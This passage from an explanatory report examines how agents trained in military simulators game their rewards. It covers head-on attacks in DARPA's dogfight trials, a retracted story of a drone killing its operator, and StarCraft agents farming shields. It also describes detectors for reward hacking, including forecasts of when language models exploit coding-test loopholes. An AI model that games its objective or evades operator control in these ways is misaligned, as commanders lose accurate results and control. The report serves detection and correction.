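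damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

The attacker's direction of approach made no difference. According to The War Zone, two aircraft flying straight at each other are within gun range for around three seconds. If they close at a steady speed, a perfectly aimed pass does 1.5 units of damage. A pilot following 2,500 feet behind an enemy would need 7.5 seconds of perfect aim to do the same damage. A head-on attack also avoids the hard part of a dogfight, which is manoeuvring to get behind the enemy.

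Heron's agent took full advantage of this. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the agent turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew straight at it while firing and veered away at the last moment, sometimes less than 100 feet from a collision. Banger never fired a shot and survived the first passes only in the final fight, by manoeuvring hard to avoid them. Two of the policies that Pope and colleagues trained also learned to attack head-on, because their reward for aiming at the enemy did not depend on which way the enemy was facing.

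The simulator left out several things that make such attacks difficult or dangerous:

- **Training rules.** American pilots may not practise head-on gun attacks, because of the risk of collision, and normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart.
- **Collisions and debris.** A pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. Pope and colleagues list only two ways to lose, which are taking too much gun damage and dropping below 1,000 feet.
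- **Uncertainty.** The agents received the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude at every moment, without any sensor error.
- **Gunnery.** A real pilot has to judge range and aim ahead of a moving target. In the simulator, pointing at the target was enough.

The tactic was easy to notice because pilots and commentators were watching the fights live. Aviation Today (2020) quoted an Air Force weapons school graduate who called the agent's aim "superhuman" but pointed out that no pilot has perfect information about both aircraft in real combat. DeMay and colleagues also call perfect information unrealistic. Dan Javorsek, who ran the contest for DARPA, told The Next Web (2020) that the agent could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered.

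The training rules also make the 5–0 result harder to interpret. Pilots aren't allowed to practise head-on gun attacks, so they are unlikely to use or expect them, whereas the agent had practised under the contest's rules for a year. Part of its advantage may have come from the pilots' training rules. That part could carry over to a real war, at least until pilots changed their habits. However, The War Zone notes that a head-on shot would have a low chance of success even without the ban.

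### From the simulator to a real F-16

DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that an AI agent can fly with safety pilots on board. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulation results. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulations without rules against overstressing the airframe. The developers added such rules before the live flights. Without them, an agent might win by turning so hard that a real aircraft would break up.

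DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the team also trained and tested agents for compliance with flight limits, collision avoidance, combat training rules and the need for a clear line of fire. In 2023 the X-62A flew against F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet in nose-to-nose passes, and that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* adds that, according to DARPA, the AI broke no training rules.

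These flights show that agents can fly safely with many of the constraints restored, but not whether the head-on attack would still work under them. The weapons in the first flights were simulated, and the programme's manager would not say who won the dogfights, citing classification. A fair test would compare the same agent's results with perfect and imperfect sensors, and then with and without the training rules. This would show how much the agent gained from information that real sensors could not provide, and how much it gained by ignoring a rule that a wartime commander might relax.

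A later project came closer to testing a single tactic. In 2025, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that dodge missiles. Aerospace America reports that the agents trained in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, so that they could not depend on one simulator's quirks, and that at least five then flew the X-62A. To turn left, a pilot would normally roll left and pull back on the stick. One agent rolled right and pushed forward, which left the crew floating out of their seats. The pilots did not always recognise its moves as standard techniques, but the real aircraft could perform them. The missiles were simulated, so the flights tested whether an aircraft can make such a turn, but not whether the turn would defeat a real missile.

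### The Army's planning simulator

The US Army Research Laboratory found that an agent could test the simulator. OpSim, the planning simulator the laboratory also used for the TigerClaw scenario, can run a five-hour battle 270 times in under three seconds. In *Peering Through the Fog of War*, Park, Logie and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in OpSim for about a million battles over two weeks. As in the laboratory's earlier OpSim work, the reward covered losses and distance from the objectives. The designers blocked the agent's command to fire until a unit had detected its target well enough.

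Park and colleagues report that the agent's search for reward helped them find "unexpected behaviors in the simulator", and they suggest using such findings to make the simulator's models more realistic. They do not say what the behaviours were or what anybody changed. The case is useful evidence that a trained agent can expose weaknesses in a serious military simulator, but it tells us little about how bad those weaknesses were.

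The finished agent sent an armoured company by a northern route that the human planners had not chosen, avoided detection and attacked the enemy's artillery early. In ten test battles it destroyed the whole enemy force, and the only Blue units it lost were scouts and an armoured platoon, in fewer than a fifth of cases. The route might also work in a real battle. But it might work only because OpSim's sensors miss vehicles that a real enemy would see, or because the simulated enemy followed a fixed plan written by a person and did not learn from earlier defeats.

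The restored-constraint test here would give the enemy better sensors along the northern route, or let it move its artillery once it discovers the attack. Park and colleagues propose strengthening the enemy's plan with what they had learned from the agent, and acknowledge that equipment and terrain varied little in the training environments. If the route still worked under those conditions, a commander would have a much better reason to consider it.

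### Failure or discovery?

People disagree about whether exploits like these are failures. DARPA's Gamebreaker programme, which Javorsek also managed, set out to find them. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* reports that the defence company Northrop Grumman received about $1 million to build an agent that would look for "broken states" in Command: Modern Operations, a commercial simulator of naval and air warfare. These are situations in which one player gains an unexpected advantage while staying within the rules.

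The argument for doing this is that game designers try to give both sides a fair chance, whereas a commander wants as unfair an advantage as possible. Javorsek hoped that a method for measuring balance in commercial games could later be used to create imbalance in the military's own wargames. An agent that plays only as people expect would be of little use for this, and an enemy may not play as expected either.

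Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, offers a good example of a legitimate surprise. Meta's agent Diplodocus played a version in which players cannot talk to each other. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that in one game it abandoned all of England, its home territory, then later retook it and finished in a very strong position. Experienced players would normally defend their home. The agent had exploited no bug and broken no rule, and Zijlstra became more willing to give up home territory for safer ground elsewhere.

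An exploit may not be a discovery, because a simulator's rules include its mistakes. If Command gives a missile the wrong speed, an agent may build a strategy that depends on that speed without breaking any rules. Northrop Grumman can correct some of these mistakes by replacing the game's public data with more accurate figures. Analysts who do not know the true speed could test the strategy across the range of plausible speeds, because a strategy that wins at only one of them is a poor basis for a plan.

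The StarCraft agents' trick caused another problem, even if nobody intended to use it. Training rewarded the agents for leaving the battle, so they learned little about how to fight. The result would have been useful to a tester looking for bugs, but a researcher who wanted agents that could command an army had to fix the boundary and train again.

Both sides are right about some cases. An exploit helps an engineer repair a simulator whether or not it would work in reality. It helps a commander choose a plan only if it still works once the missing constraint is restored. Even then, it may depend on the opponent not knowing about it. Diplodocus also tended to play Germany as a naval power, leaving its western border weak. This worked because most players of France did not see a fleet-based Germany as a threat and chose not to attack. The strategy doesn't rely on a missing rule, but it could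 fail against a French player who has seen it before.

### The 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator

One widely repeated example does not belong among these cases. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. In his account, a human operator sometimes forbade an attack, so the drone killed the operator. When the drone learned that it lost points for doing so, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give it orders. News reports presented the story as an actual Air Force simulation.

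Hamilton soon told the Society that he had misspoken. He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had never run such a test, although he still thought the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokeswoman, Ann Stefanek, also denied that the service had run such a simulation. The story is therefore not evidence that any agent has behaved this way.

The thought experiment also depends on an odd rule. Killing the operator helps the drone only if it may attack whenever nobody has told it to stop. If the simulator required the operator's approval before every shot, a drone with a dead operator or a broken radio could not attack or earn more points.

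## Detecting the gap in a trained agent

Designers can observe a trained agent's behavior directly by having it play thousands of games overnight while the simulator records every move. But the agent has learned to raise its training reward, and often the game score too, so high values may be little evidence of whether it would serve a commander. The designer also needs measures that were not used in training.

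### Scoring the agent on something else

A direct check is to score the agent on a measure not used in its training. Black trained four agents on different rewards and compared them on Atlatl's game score. One learned from Boron, which mainly follows the game score. Another earned reward only for inflicting damage, even when the attack was unwise. A city agent earned reward for occupying cities and keeping its units grouped around them. A massing agent earned reward for keeping its units together near cities and concentrating on one enemy at a time.

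Black ran the comparison twice on boards of 5 × 5 hexagons. In the first experiment, each agent played 100,000 games with one city, two to four units a side and ten phases. In the second, each played 10,000 games with up to nine units a side, up to two cities and 25 phases. The opponent was always the same script, which attacks or defends according to the balance of strength. The table gives the average scores, with that script as the baseline.

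| Blue's player | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Boron agent | 21.8 | 144.5 |
| Massing agent | −11.5 | 60.3 |
| Damage agent | −18.2 | −232.7 |
| City agent | −103.3 | 28.0 |
| Baseline script | 69.0 | 113.3 |
| Script that goes to the nearest city | not tested | 123.6 |
| Script that goes to the nearest enemy | not tested | −119.4 |

These scores should be compared with the baseline script's averages, not with zero. When the script played both sides, Blue averaged 69 in the first experiment and 113 in the second, so something in the setup favoured Blue. In the second experiment, Red sometimes had no units at all. An agent that averaged 21.8 as Blue in the first experiment therefore scored 47 points less than the script did in the same role.

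The Boron agent's reward is the closest of the four to the game score, yet all four scripts beat the agent in the first experiment, averaging between 43 and 80. In the second experiment it beat every script. By then Black had trained it for 10 million steps instead of 2 million and changed its observations to show nearby hexagons in detail and summarise distant ones. The games were also different, so how much each change contributed is unknown. Insufficient training is a likely reason for the poor first result, and a designer who had stopped after that experiment might have spent weeks rewriting a reward that was good enough.

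The damage agent instead fell further behind the Boron agent, trailing it by 40 points in the first experiment and by 377 in the second. Larger forces and longer games spread the scores out, but the gap grew more than ninefold while the highest possible score rose only from 640 to about 1,500. Longer training may have made the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. The longer games also allowed more time to earn points from cities, which an agent that ignores cities would miss.

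The last two scripts in the table help here because they do roughly what two of the agents were rewarded for, but without any learning. The script that headed straight for the nearest enemy scored −119, so chasing damage was a poor plan in these games even when training couldn't be at fault. The script that headed for the nearest city scored 124, far above the city agent's 28. Going for cities was evidently a good plan, so the city agent either learned it badly or suffered from the part of its reward that kept its units bunched together.

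A fuller version of this check would score every agent on every reward. If the damage agent inflicts more damage than the Boron agent but has a lower game score, it has learned its reward well and the reward is at fault. If it inflicts less damage, it has not learned its reward, and its low game score is weak evidence about the reward itself. Black's comparison reports only game scores, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

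A higher game score also doesn't prove that a reward is closer to that score. Black also trained "managers", which tell groups of three units where to go. A manager rewarded for occupying cities averaged 53.0, while one trained on a version of Boron averaged 0.4 despite training for twice as many steps. A narrow reward that only roughly stands in for the score can be easier to learn from, so an agent trained on it may outscore one that has learned a better objective badly.

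Black deliberately specialised some of these agents to build a collection from which a program could choose a suitable player in each position. Adding the damage and city agents to a collection of six raised its average from 125.5 to 130.5, but the difference was not significant in Black's statistical test. The program chose the damage agent for 2.9 percent of decisions and the city agent for 1.9 percent. Their low averages don't show whether they were useful in those positions or the program misjudged them.

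All of these results compare training rewards with the game score, but none compares the game score with a commander's judgement, so a Boron agent with 144 points could still be driving through cities and leaving them. For the relief column, the designer could record whether Blue holds the city throughout the last three phases and how many fit units it has left. These measures are also proxies, but the agent has had no opportunity to exploit them. They stay useful only while the designer keeps them out of both training and selection, because training twenty agents and keeping the one that does best on them also optimises for them.

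### Winning, losing and running out of time

Self-play, in which agents train against versions of each other, makes a rising reward harder to interpret because both sides are changing. *MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford course project by Wang and Soatto, studied this in a simplified version of Hedgemony. The RAND Corporation designed the original game to help defence planners think about dividing limited resources between, for example, readiness and modernisation. In the simplified game, an attacker and a defender choose their moves simultaneously for 20 turns, and each sees only part of the situation.

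One pair of agents learned from the game's own scoring rules. Other agents learned from the same rules with an extra term, either a heavier penalty for bad outcomes (loss aversion) or a penalty for taking actions. Wang and Soatto saved copies of the agents throughout training. They then had every saved attacker play every saved defender and recorded how often each side won and how often time ran out. They also calculated Elo ratings, which are used in chess to estimate a player's strength from results against other rated players.

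Under the game's own rules, later versions of the agents consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. The attackers' rating climbed from below 300 to nearly 1,600, and the defenders' from around 1,000 to nearly 2,000. With the added terms, the agents explored less and became passive, and far more games ran out of time. In several runs both sides learned to protect their scores without forcing a result.

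The average reward might not have revealed this stalemate, because two agents that leave each other alone can both score reasonably well when losses are heavily penalized and acting also carries a penalty. The stalemate is immediately visible in the timeout rate. Wang and Soatto conclude that the final score is not enough to evaluate such agents, and recommend also examining timeouts, the mix of actions and groups of similar games.

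Wang and Soatto's explanation is that Hedgemony already rewards caution, so the extra terms counted it twice. That is plausible, but the cautious agents also failed to improve steadily from one generation to the next. They had made steady improvement a condition for comparing styles of play, so they report the instability as their main finding. Passive play may have been the best response to the altered reward, or the agents may have got stuck. One test would be to play an active agent, trained on the original rules, against the passive opponents and score it under the altered reward. If it scores higher than the passive agents do, training was the problem.

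A timeout is also not always a failure. A defender who deters an attack for 20 turns may have done what the government wanted. Before looking at the results, the designer has to decide which side, if either, a timeout favours.

### Watching the numbers part during training

A finished agent gives one reading of each measure. Plotting the measures throughout training shows when they separated, and the designer can then go back to an agent saved before that point. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes four ways in which a proxy and the true objective can move. In the terms used here they are:

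| Training reward | Measure of intent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The agent is learning what the designer wants |
| Rises | Falls | The agent is gaming its objective |
| Falls | Falls | Training is failing |
| Falls | Rises | The reward penalizes good behaviour |

The same plot should show the game score as a third line. If the reward rises while the score falls, as happened when the StarCraft agents learned to farm shields, the reward is a poor proxy for the score. If the reward and the score rise together while the intent measure falls, the score itself needs to be examined.

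Each point on the plot needs to average enough games to separate real differences from noise. In Black's second experiment, the averages from 10,000 games had a standard error of about 4.4 points, so individual scores had a standard deviation of around 440. With only 100 games per average, the standard error would be 44, and the difference between two averages would have a standard error of 62. The Boron agent's 31-point lead over the baseline would then be indistinguishable from noise. Playing every saved agent from the same set of starting positions removes some of this noise without requiring more games.

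The plot should also include agents of different strengths. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with deliberately faulty rewards and varied the size of the agent's neural network, how finely it could choose its actions, the noise in its observations and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour past a certain level of capability, and its true reward dropped sharply.

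Testing a small agent first to save money can miss an exploit, since the small agent may pass every check only because it is too weak to find the exploit. Even a smooth trend across three or four sizes does not rule out a jump at the next size. Pan and colleagues proposed treating the problem as anomaly detection, in which a program flags policies that behave unusually, and offered several simple detectors as a starting point.

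Later work suggests that gaming often appears suddenly within a single training run, but more often develops gradually. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, studied 15 environments and five learning methods. Gaming emerged gradually in 67 percent of cases, suddenly in 24 percent and intermittently in 9 percent, mostly between the 200th and 800th episode. The sudden cases took only 10 to 20 episodes. These shares are rough because experts had labelled only 2,156 of the study's 15,247 episodes. The shares also describe changes within a run, while most of Pan's comparisons are between agents. An agent can start gaming gradually during one run while a slightly larger agent behaves quite differently from the outset.

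How suddenly the gaming began varied with the learning method. Onset was sudden in 34 percent of cases with A3C, a method that explores aggressively, and gradual in 78 percent of cases with SAC, which changes its policy more cautiously. A designer using a method like A3C should therefore save and test the agent more often.

One clean run is also weak evidence that the next will be clean. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models to write code in environments with known loopholes. When they repeated a run with the same settings but a different random seed, the models began exploiting the loophole at a different time. Models that cheated more often before training did not necessarily learn to cheat sooner. If something similar holds for combat agents, a designer should train several copies and plot each one separately, since an average can hide a copy that games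 its score.

### Taking the score apart

When the lines on the plot separate, the next step is to find out where the points came from, because very different games can produce the same total. The city agent averaged −103 in Black's first experiment. Black reports only totals, so the two breakdowns that follow are invented. If the average consisted of −150 for cities and +47 for combat, the agent would have failed to hold the city, which means it has not learned its job. If it consisted of +60 for cities and −163 for combat, the agent would have held the city but taken heavy losses, which means its reward needs a term for losses. The simulator already computes the two parts and could save them separately.

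The designer should look at how each part of the score changes during training as well as its final size. If an agent's combat points double while its city points stay flat, it has found either a better way to fight or a way to earn the same combat points repeatedly. To tell which, the designer can compare the points earned from each kind of event with the maximum available without repeating events. Five enemy units with a strength of 100 each can take 500 points of damage in total. If an agent is credited with 700, either some units have healed or the simulator has counted some damage twice.

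An agent may also repeat something with no natural maximum, such as moving towards the enemy, and so never exceed such a limit. The designer can look for these loops by searching the record for repeated states. A unit has completed a loop of this kind if it returns to the same hexagon with the same strength, facing the same enemy, and the agent has earned reward in between. With ten units on the board, the whole position will hardly ever repeat exactly, so following one unit at a time works better.

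Looking for unusual behaviour may miss loops altogether. One of the detectors that Shihab and colleagues tested learns how often each action follows the previous two in normal play, then calculates the perplexity of a new sequence of N actions:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(aᵢ | aᵢ₋₂, aᵢ₋₁))

Here P is the probability, in normal play, of action aᵢ after the two actions before it. If every action had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. The detector flags a game whose perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the average. StarCraft's Stalkers have to shoot and retreat repeatedly to survive against Zealots. If each action in that pattern has a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is only 1.25. A team that farms shields by shooting and retreating would therefore have a lower perplexity than usual, and the detector would not flag it.

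Repetition can also be legitimate, as when artillery fires at the same road junction all night or a patrol walks the same route every day. The search therefore produces a list of games for someone to review. It will not find an agent that exploits its score without repeating anything, such as the force that abandoned a town only once to chase retreating units.

### Officers and replays

Somebody who understands the mission eventually has to watch the agent play. Researchers who watched the StarCraft agents play saw them run off the field, though the reward had shown no sign of a problem. Choosing which games to watch is difficult because Black's first experiment alone produced 1.2 million, far more than an officer could review at ten minutes per replay.

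A random sample is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If an agent exploits something in 5 percent of its games, a random sample of 20 games has a 36 percent chance of including none of them. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the officer would have to watch 59 games, which takes about ten hours.

The highest-scoring games are a better place to start, because an exploit that raises the score will be more common among them. If it appears in half of the top-scoring games, ten replays will almost certainly include it. The designer should also make a second list sorted by training reward, since the shield farmers would have been at the top of that list but nowhere near the top of one sorted by wins. Games that score high but do badly on the intent measures are also worth watching.

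The officers also need to watch some randomly chosen games, because high-scoring games may not be typical of the agent's play and can't be used to estimate how common a problem is. If the officers see no sign of a problem in 60 random replays, the designer can be about 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than 5 percent of games against that opponent on that map.

As in the ranking test on paper, the officers should not see the score. It may also help to hide the mission at first and ask them what they think the force was trying to do. If three officers independently say it was hunting trucks when its orders were to take a bridge, the designer learns more than a mark out of ten would show. The officers can then read the orders and judge whether the force carried them out within the limits.

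Shihab and colleagues had three reinforcement learning specialists label episodes for specification gaming, and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.847. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. The specialists found gaming in 21.3 percent of episodes. Two people who each flagged that share at random would agree about 66 percent of the time, and a kappa of 0.847 corresponds to about 95 percent agreement. Officers will probably agree less often, because the specialists were judging mostly simple tasks whose true objective a panel had already settled, while two good officers can disagree about whether a counterattack from a defended fort was bold or reckless.

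Where they disagree, the orders may be at fault rather than the agent. Officers can also reject a move just because it is unfamiliar, as expert Diplomacy players might have done when Meta's agent gave up England. The designer should ask what would go wrong if a real force did the same, and test that in the simulator where possible. People watching a replay can also miss problems that the display doesn't show, such as tanks reaching the river with no fuel left.

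People can judge qualities that no existing measure captures. In a simulated competitive game, Shihab and colleagues found agents that won 89 percent of their games but scored only 23 percent on a measure of how well they played, a gap that a designer who looked only at wins would have missed.

### Changing the opponent, the map and the clock

Even if an officer approves of every replay, the agent may have learned only to beat one particular enemy. Every score in Black's experiments comes from games against the same script the agents trained against. The Boron agent's 144 points may reflect sound tactics or a weakness in that script. The designer should test the agent against other scripts, older versions of itself and a person. A harder test is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it.

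Changing the map can have drastic effects. Black went on to test layered forces on a board of 20 × 20 hexagons, with 9 to 27 units a side, one or two cities and 80 phases. "Commanders" assigned large areas to managers, managers assigned smaller areas within them, and individual units then moved and fought. These are some of the average scores over 10,000 games:

| Blue's player | Average score |
|---|---|
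| Baseline script, with no layers | 94.5 |
| City-first scripts at all three levels | −8.8 |
| Balanced scripts above, baseline script for units | −151.7 |
| Balanced scripts above, units choosing among 11 players | −920.8 |
| All three levels choosing among several players | −948.6 |
| Learned city agents at all three levels | −1,669.9 |
| Scripts above, Boron agent for units | −1,699.3 |

The Boron agent was the best player on small boards, but on the large map it was part of the worst combination. Black suggests that the learned agents did not generalise from their training boards, but also notes that layers of decisions can interfere with each other and that nobody had retuned the parts to work together. The results do not distinguish between these causes, but they show that a good result on a small board did not predict performance on a large one.

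In the forces in the fourth and fifth rows, a neural network predicted the final score that each available player would achieve, and the program picked the player with the highest prediction. This method had outscored every individual player on small boards, but on the large map, letting the units choose this way lowered the average score by 769 points compared with the baseline script under the same managers. The units' networks had been trained on 5 × 5 boards. If their predictions were less reliable on the large map, picking the highest one would tend to select the player whose score they overestimated most. Black did not test this explanation, but the same risk arises whenever a program maximises a learned estimate of the score in unfamiliar positions.

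City-first scripts did best among the layered forces but still scored about 103 points below the baseline. Black took this as a sign that cities matter a lot in Atlatl's scoring, and that the combat model and scoring system need to fit the behaviour the designer wants. With 20 phases instead of 80, the cities would be worth at most 480 points instead of 1,920, and a force that went for the enemy first might score higher. If the preferred plan changes with the number of phases while the mission stays the same, the plan is being determined by the relative point values in the score.

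Many games also end at a fixed time, which encourages a last-minute rush. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes games that last a set number of turns, after which the side with the higher share of victory tiles wins. A designer can test for rushes by having the same script play both forces for another ten turns after the official end. If Blue loses half its tiles immediately, its final position was much weaker than the score suggested.

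The designer can also change details that should make no difference, which tests the score as much as the agent. For example, they can recompute the score of a recorded Atlatl game with an extra, empty village on the map, or recompute the Boron reward with longer or shorter steps. Since neither change affects the battle, the score and the reward should stay the same.

A poor result on a new map does not prove that the agent was gaming its old one, because the agent may only be failing on unfamiliar terrain. To find out which, the designer should train a new agent on the new map or script the tactic there, as with a repaired simulator.

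### Automated detectors

Since nobody can watch a million games, researchers have built programs that flag suspicious ones. Shihab and colleagues combined six detectors. One tracks the ratio of an agent's reward to its performance on the true objective and flags values too far from the usual one. Another tracks the correlation between the two over 50 steps at a time and flags a drop of more than 0.5. A third, the perplexity detector, looks for odd sequences of actions. The rest look for scores far outside the normal range, strange patterns in the reward signal, and direct interference with the program that computes the reward.

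On the episodes that experts had labelled, 78.4 percent of the combined system's alarms were correct (its precision), and it caught 81.7 percent of the real cases (its recall). The best general-purpose method in the comparison had a precision of 72.4 percent and a recall of 67.1 percent. For specification gaming alone, the combined system's figures were a little higher than its overall results, at 82.3 percent precision and 87.1 percent recall.

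The usefulness of such a detector depends on how common gaming is. Gaming was frequent in the labelled episodes, at about 213 in every 1,000. At that rate, the system would catch 174 cases per 1,000 episodes and raise 48 false alarms. If only 10 episodes in 1,000 involved gaming and the system's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 8 and raise about 60 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct. That could still be worthwhile, because an officer would have 68 replays to watch instead of 1,000. But the system would miss two of the ten cases, so an absence of alarms would not show that the agent was free of gaming.

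The test environments included Atari games, simulated walking robots and simple navigation tasks, but no combat simulation. The detectors that compare reward with performance also need the true objective in numerical form. Shihab and colleagues had five experts agree on an objective for each environment over three rounds of discussion, and they acknowledge that the system is of limited use where people dispute the objective. A military designer's original problem is expressing what the commander wants as a number. The intent measures from earlier checks could serve as the objective, but the detector would then be only as good as those measures.

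Deng and colleagues tried to predict gaming before a training run begins. Their program, SimHack, forecasts the onset, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit a loophole. For each training problem, it keeps the probabilities S that an attempt will be correct, exploit the loophole or do something else. It repeatedly draws a batch of attempts, B, from these probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form, the update is

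S (next step) ∝ α(B) × S + β(B)

The multiplier α strengthens or weakens each existing tendency, and β adds new ones, for example when a trick found on one problem spreads to others. SimHack learns both from a few real training runs.

An invented example shows why an exploit's rarity offers little reassurance. Suppose a model starts with 30 percent correct attempts, 5 percent exploits and 65 percent other failures, and that each step multiplies these shares by 1.1, 1.5 and 0.9, then rescales them to total 100 percent. Exploits first exceed 50 percent at step 8. If they had started at 1 percent, with the difference added to the other failures, they would have done so at step 12, only four steps later.

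SimHack used ten runs of a small language model to forecast eight training set-ups for a model roughly seven times as large. Its forecast of the typical onset was off by 11.3 percent, or about 23 steps for an onset at step 200. Five real runs of the larger model gave a worse estimate, off by 23.5 percent. SimHack also ranked the set-ups by risk fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Deng and colleagues used it to choose the order of the training problems, and found orders that let training run 96.6 percent longer before exploits took over.

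These results all come from programming exercises with two known loopholes, and SimHack has not been tried on combat. A designer could apply it there by treating each scenario as a training problem and sorting games into those that achieve the mission, those that exploit a known fault and the rest. The designer would need a reliable way to recognise the fault, and SimHack cannot forecast an exploit that nobody has described. For example, it could have estimated when StarCraft agents would begin to farm shields only if someone had already seen agents do it.

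## Correcting the objective

The remedy depends on what is at fault. Developers can change a faulty training reward without changing how the agent is scored, and if the simulator has a bug, they need to fix it. The problem is harder when an agent earns a high score in a way the commander rejects, because then someone has to correct the objective itself.

### Rewriting the score

The quickest remedy is to edit the formula. The designer can apply the new version to saved games before training anything, which takes seconds.

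In game D, one of the six games ranked earlier by the commander waiting for a relief column, a Blue unit drove through the city once and earned 192 points. If the designer awards city points only for phases in which a unit is in the city, game D falls to 24 points. The other games' scores stay the same, assuming the side holding the city always kept a unit there. Game D then scores below games B and C, as the commander wanted, but also below game A, in which Blue lost the city to Red and which the commander considered the worst of all. The change corrects the order of two pairs of games and makes one pair wrong that was right before, so the coefficient of agreement with the commander rises only from 0.2 to 0.33.

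The new formula also creates a new exploit. A garrison with a strength of 50 earns as much as a fresh one, so the agent may leave its weakest unit in the city and send the others to inflict damage. The ranking test would not detect this, because none of the six games contains a weak garrison.

After each patch, the designer has to repeat the checks on paper, train a new agent and watch it play. When SMAC's developers stopped agents from farming shields, the agents went on to break the simulator. Patching works well for a fault that the designer can describe exactly, such as awarding points for an empty city. If every new agent finds another fault, the designer probably needs a different kind of remedy.

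### Penalties and limits

A common fix is to subtract points when the agent does something the commander forbids. The agent still does it whenever the act earns more points than the penalty removes.

Corbett's reward for an attack, with its 5 points for victory, 0.45 for each enemy killed and −0.50 for each friendly death, shows how this works. Leaving out movement and discounting, a squad that destroys ten enemies and loses nine of its own soldiers earns 5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 5 points, while a squad that stays out of the fight earns nothing. Suppose the commander will accept two deaths at most. The designer could raise the penalty to 3.50, with these results:

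| Penalty per death | Enemy soldiers | Victory with two dead | Victory with three dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| 3.50 | 10 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| 3.50 | 20 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 3.50 | 3 | −0.65 | −4.15 |

The higher penalty works against ten enemies, but against twenty the agent again scores higher by allowing a third death. With only three enemies, it scores higher by staying at home than by winning with two dead, which the commander would have accepted. The commander's limit is the same in every row, but the penalty needed to enforce it depends on how much the agent can gain.

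Recent air-combat studies mostly use penalties. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) describes its rules on staying inside the mission airspace as constraints but enforces them by subtracting points, so an agent would still score higher by crossing the boundary if the reward outside were large enough. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an aircraft loses 5 points if it crashes or the enemy destroys it and 0.1 for each shot it fires, so the penalty for fifty shots equals the penalty for losing the aircraft.

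Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state the limit directly. For the squad, the problem becomes

maximise J_score(π) subject to J_deaths(π) ≤ 2

where J is the average total under policy π. A common way to solve it is to train the agent on

J_score(π) − λ × (J_deaths(π) − 2)

and adjust the multiplier λ during training. While average deaths exceed two, the program raises λ, and when they fall below two, it lowers λ again. The agent still faces a price at each moment, but the program keeps changing that price until the agent respects the limit. The designer has to choose only the limit, which a commander can understand and discuss.

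The best evidence that this is easier than choosing penalties comes from video games. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a goal while obeying rules such as staying off lava 99 percent of the time. They first tried penalties, testing seven sizes for each rule. With two rules, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both and still did the main task well. With three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

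With constrained training, the agent learned to obey each of five rules when they were imposed one at a time. When all five were imposed together, it obeyed them but never learned to reach the goal, much as a squad can avoid casualties by staying in camp. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a requirement that the agent reach the goal in 99 percent of its attempts.

A limit on an average can still permit disasters. A squad that loses nobody in four battles and all ten soldiers in the fifth averages two deaths per battle. The designer could instead require that at most 5 percent of battles end with more than two deaths. For acts the commander never allows, removing the action is safer, as Park and colleagues did when they blocked firing at poorly detected targets. This works only if the simulator can detect when the act is forbidden.

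The limit is also a measure, and like any measure it can fail to capture the commander's intent. Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues found this in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), a paper from the Netherlands' aerospace centre and its Faculty of Military Sciences. They trained an agent to play microRTS while following 16 commands, such as OFFENSE or HEAVY (build heavy units). Each command had a test of success, which the agent was supposed to pass at least 80 percent of the time.

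By the end of training, every command had a success rate of at least 75 percent, and the rate for OFFENSE was 79 percent. Leenders and colleagues then paused games at the same point, issued different commands and compared the results. After HEAVY, every new military unit was of the requested type. OFFENSE had no detectable effect. On a scale from the agent's own base at 0 to the enemy's at 1, the army's average position was 0.463 after OFFENSE and 0.469 after DEFENSE.

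The agent had passed the OFFENSE test because the command usually came when it had an army and would have advanced anyway. Leenders and colleagues recommend also measuring obedience during training by comparing what the agent does with and without the command. A military designer could test a rule of engagement the same way, by running identical battles with and without the rule. If the agent fires at the same targets in both, it may have complied only by chance.

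This is the recent test of constrained learning that comes closest to military command, although the game is simple and each result came from a single training run.

### Learning from commanders' comparisons

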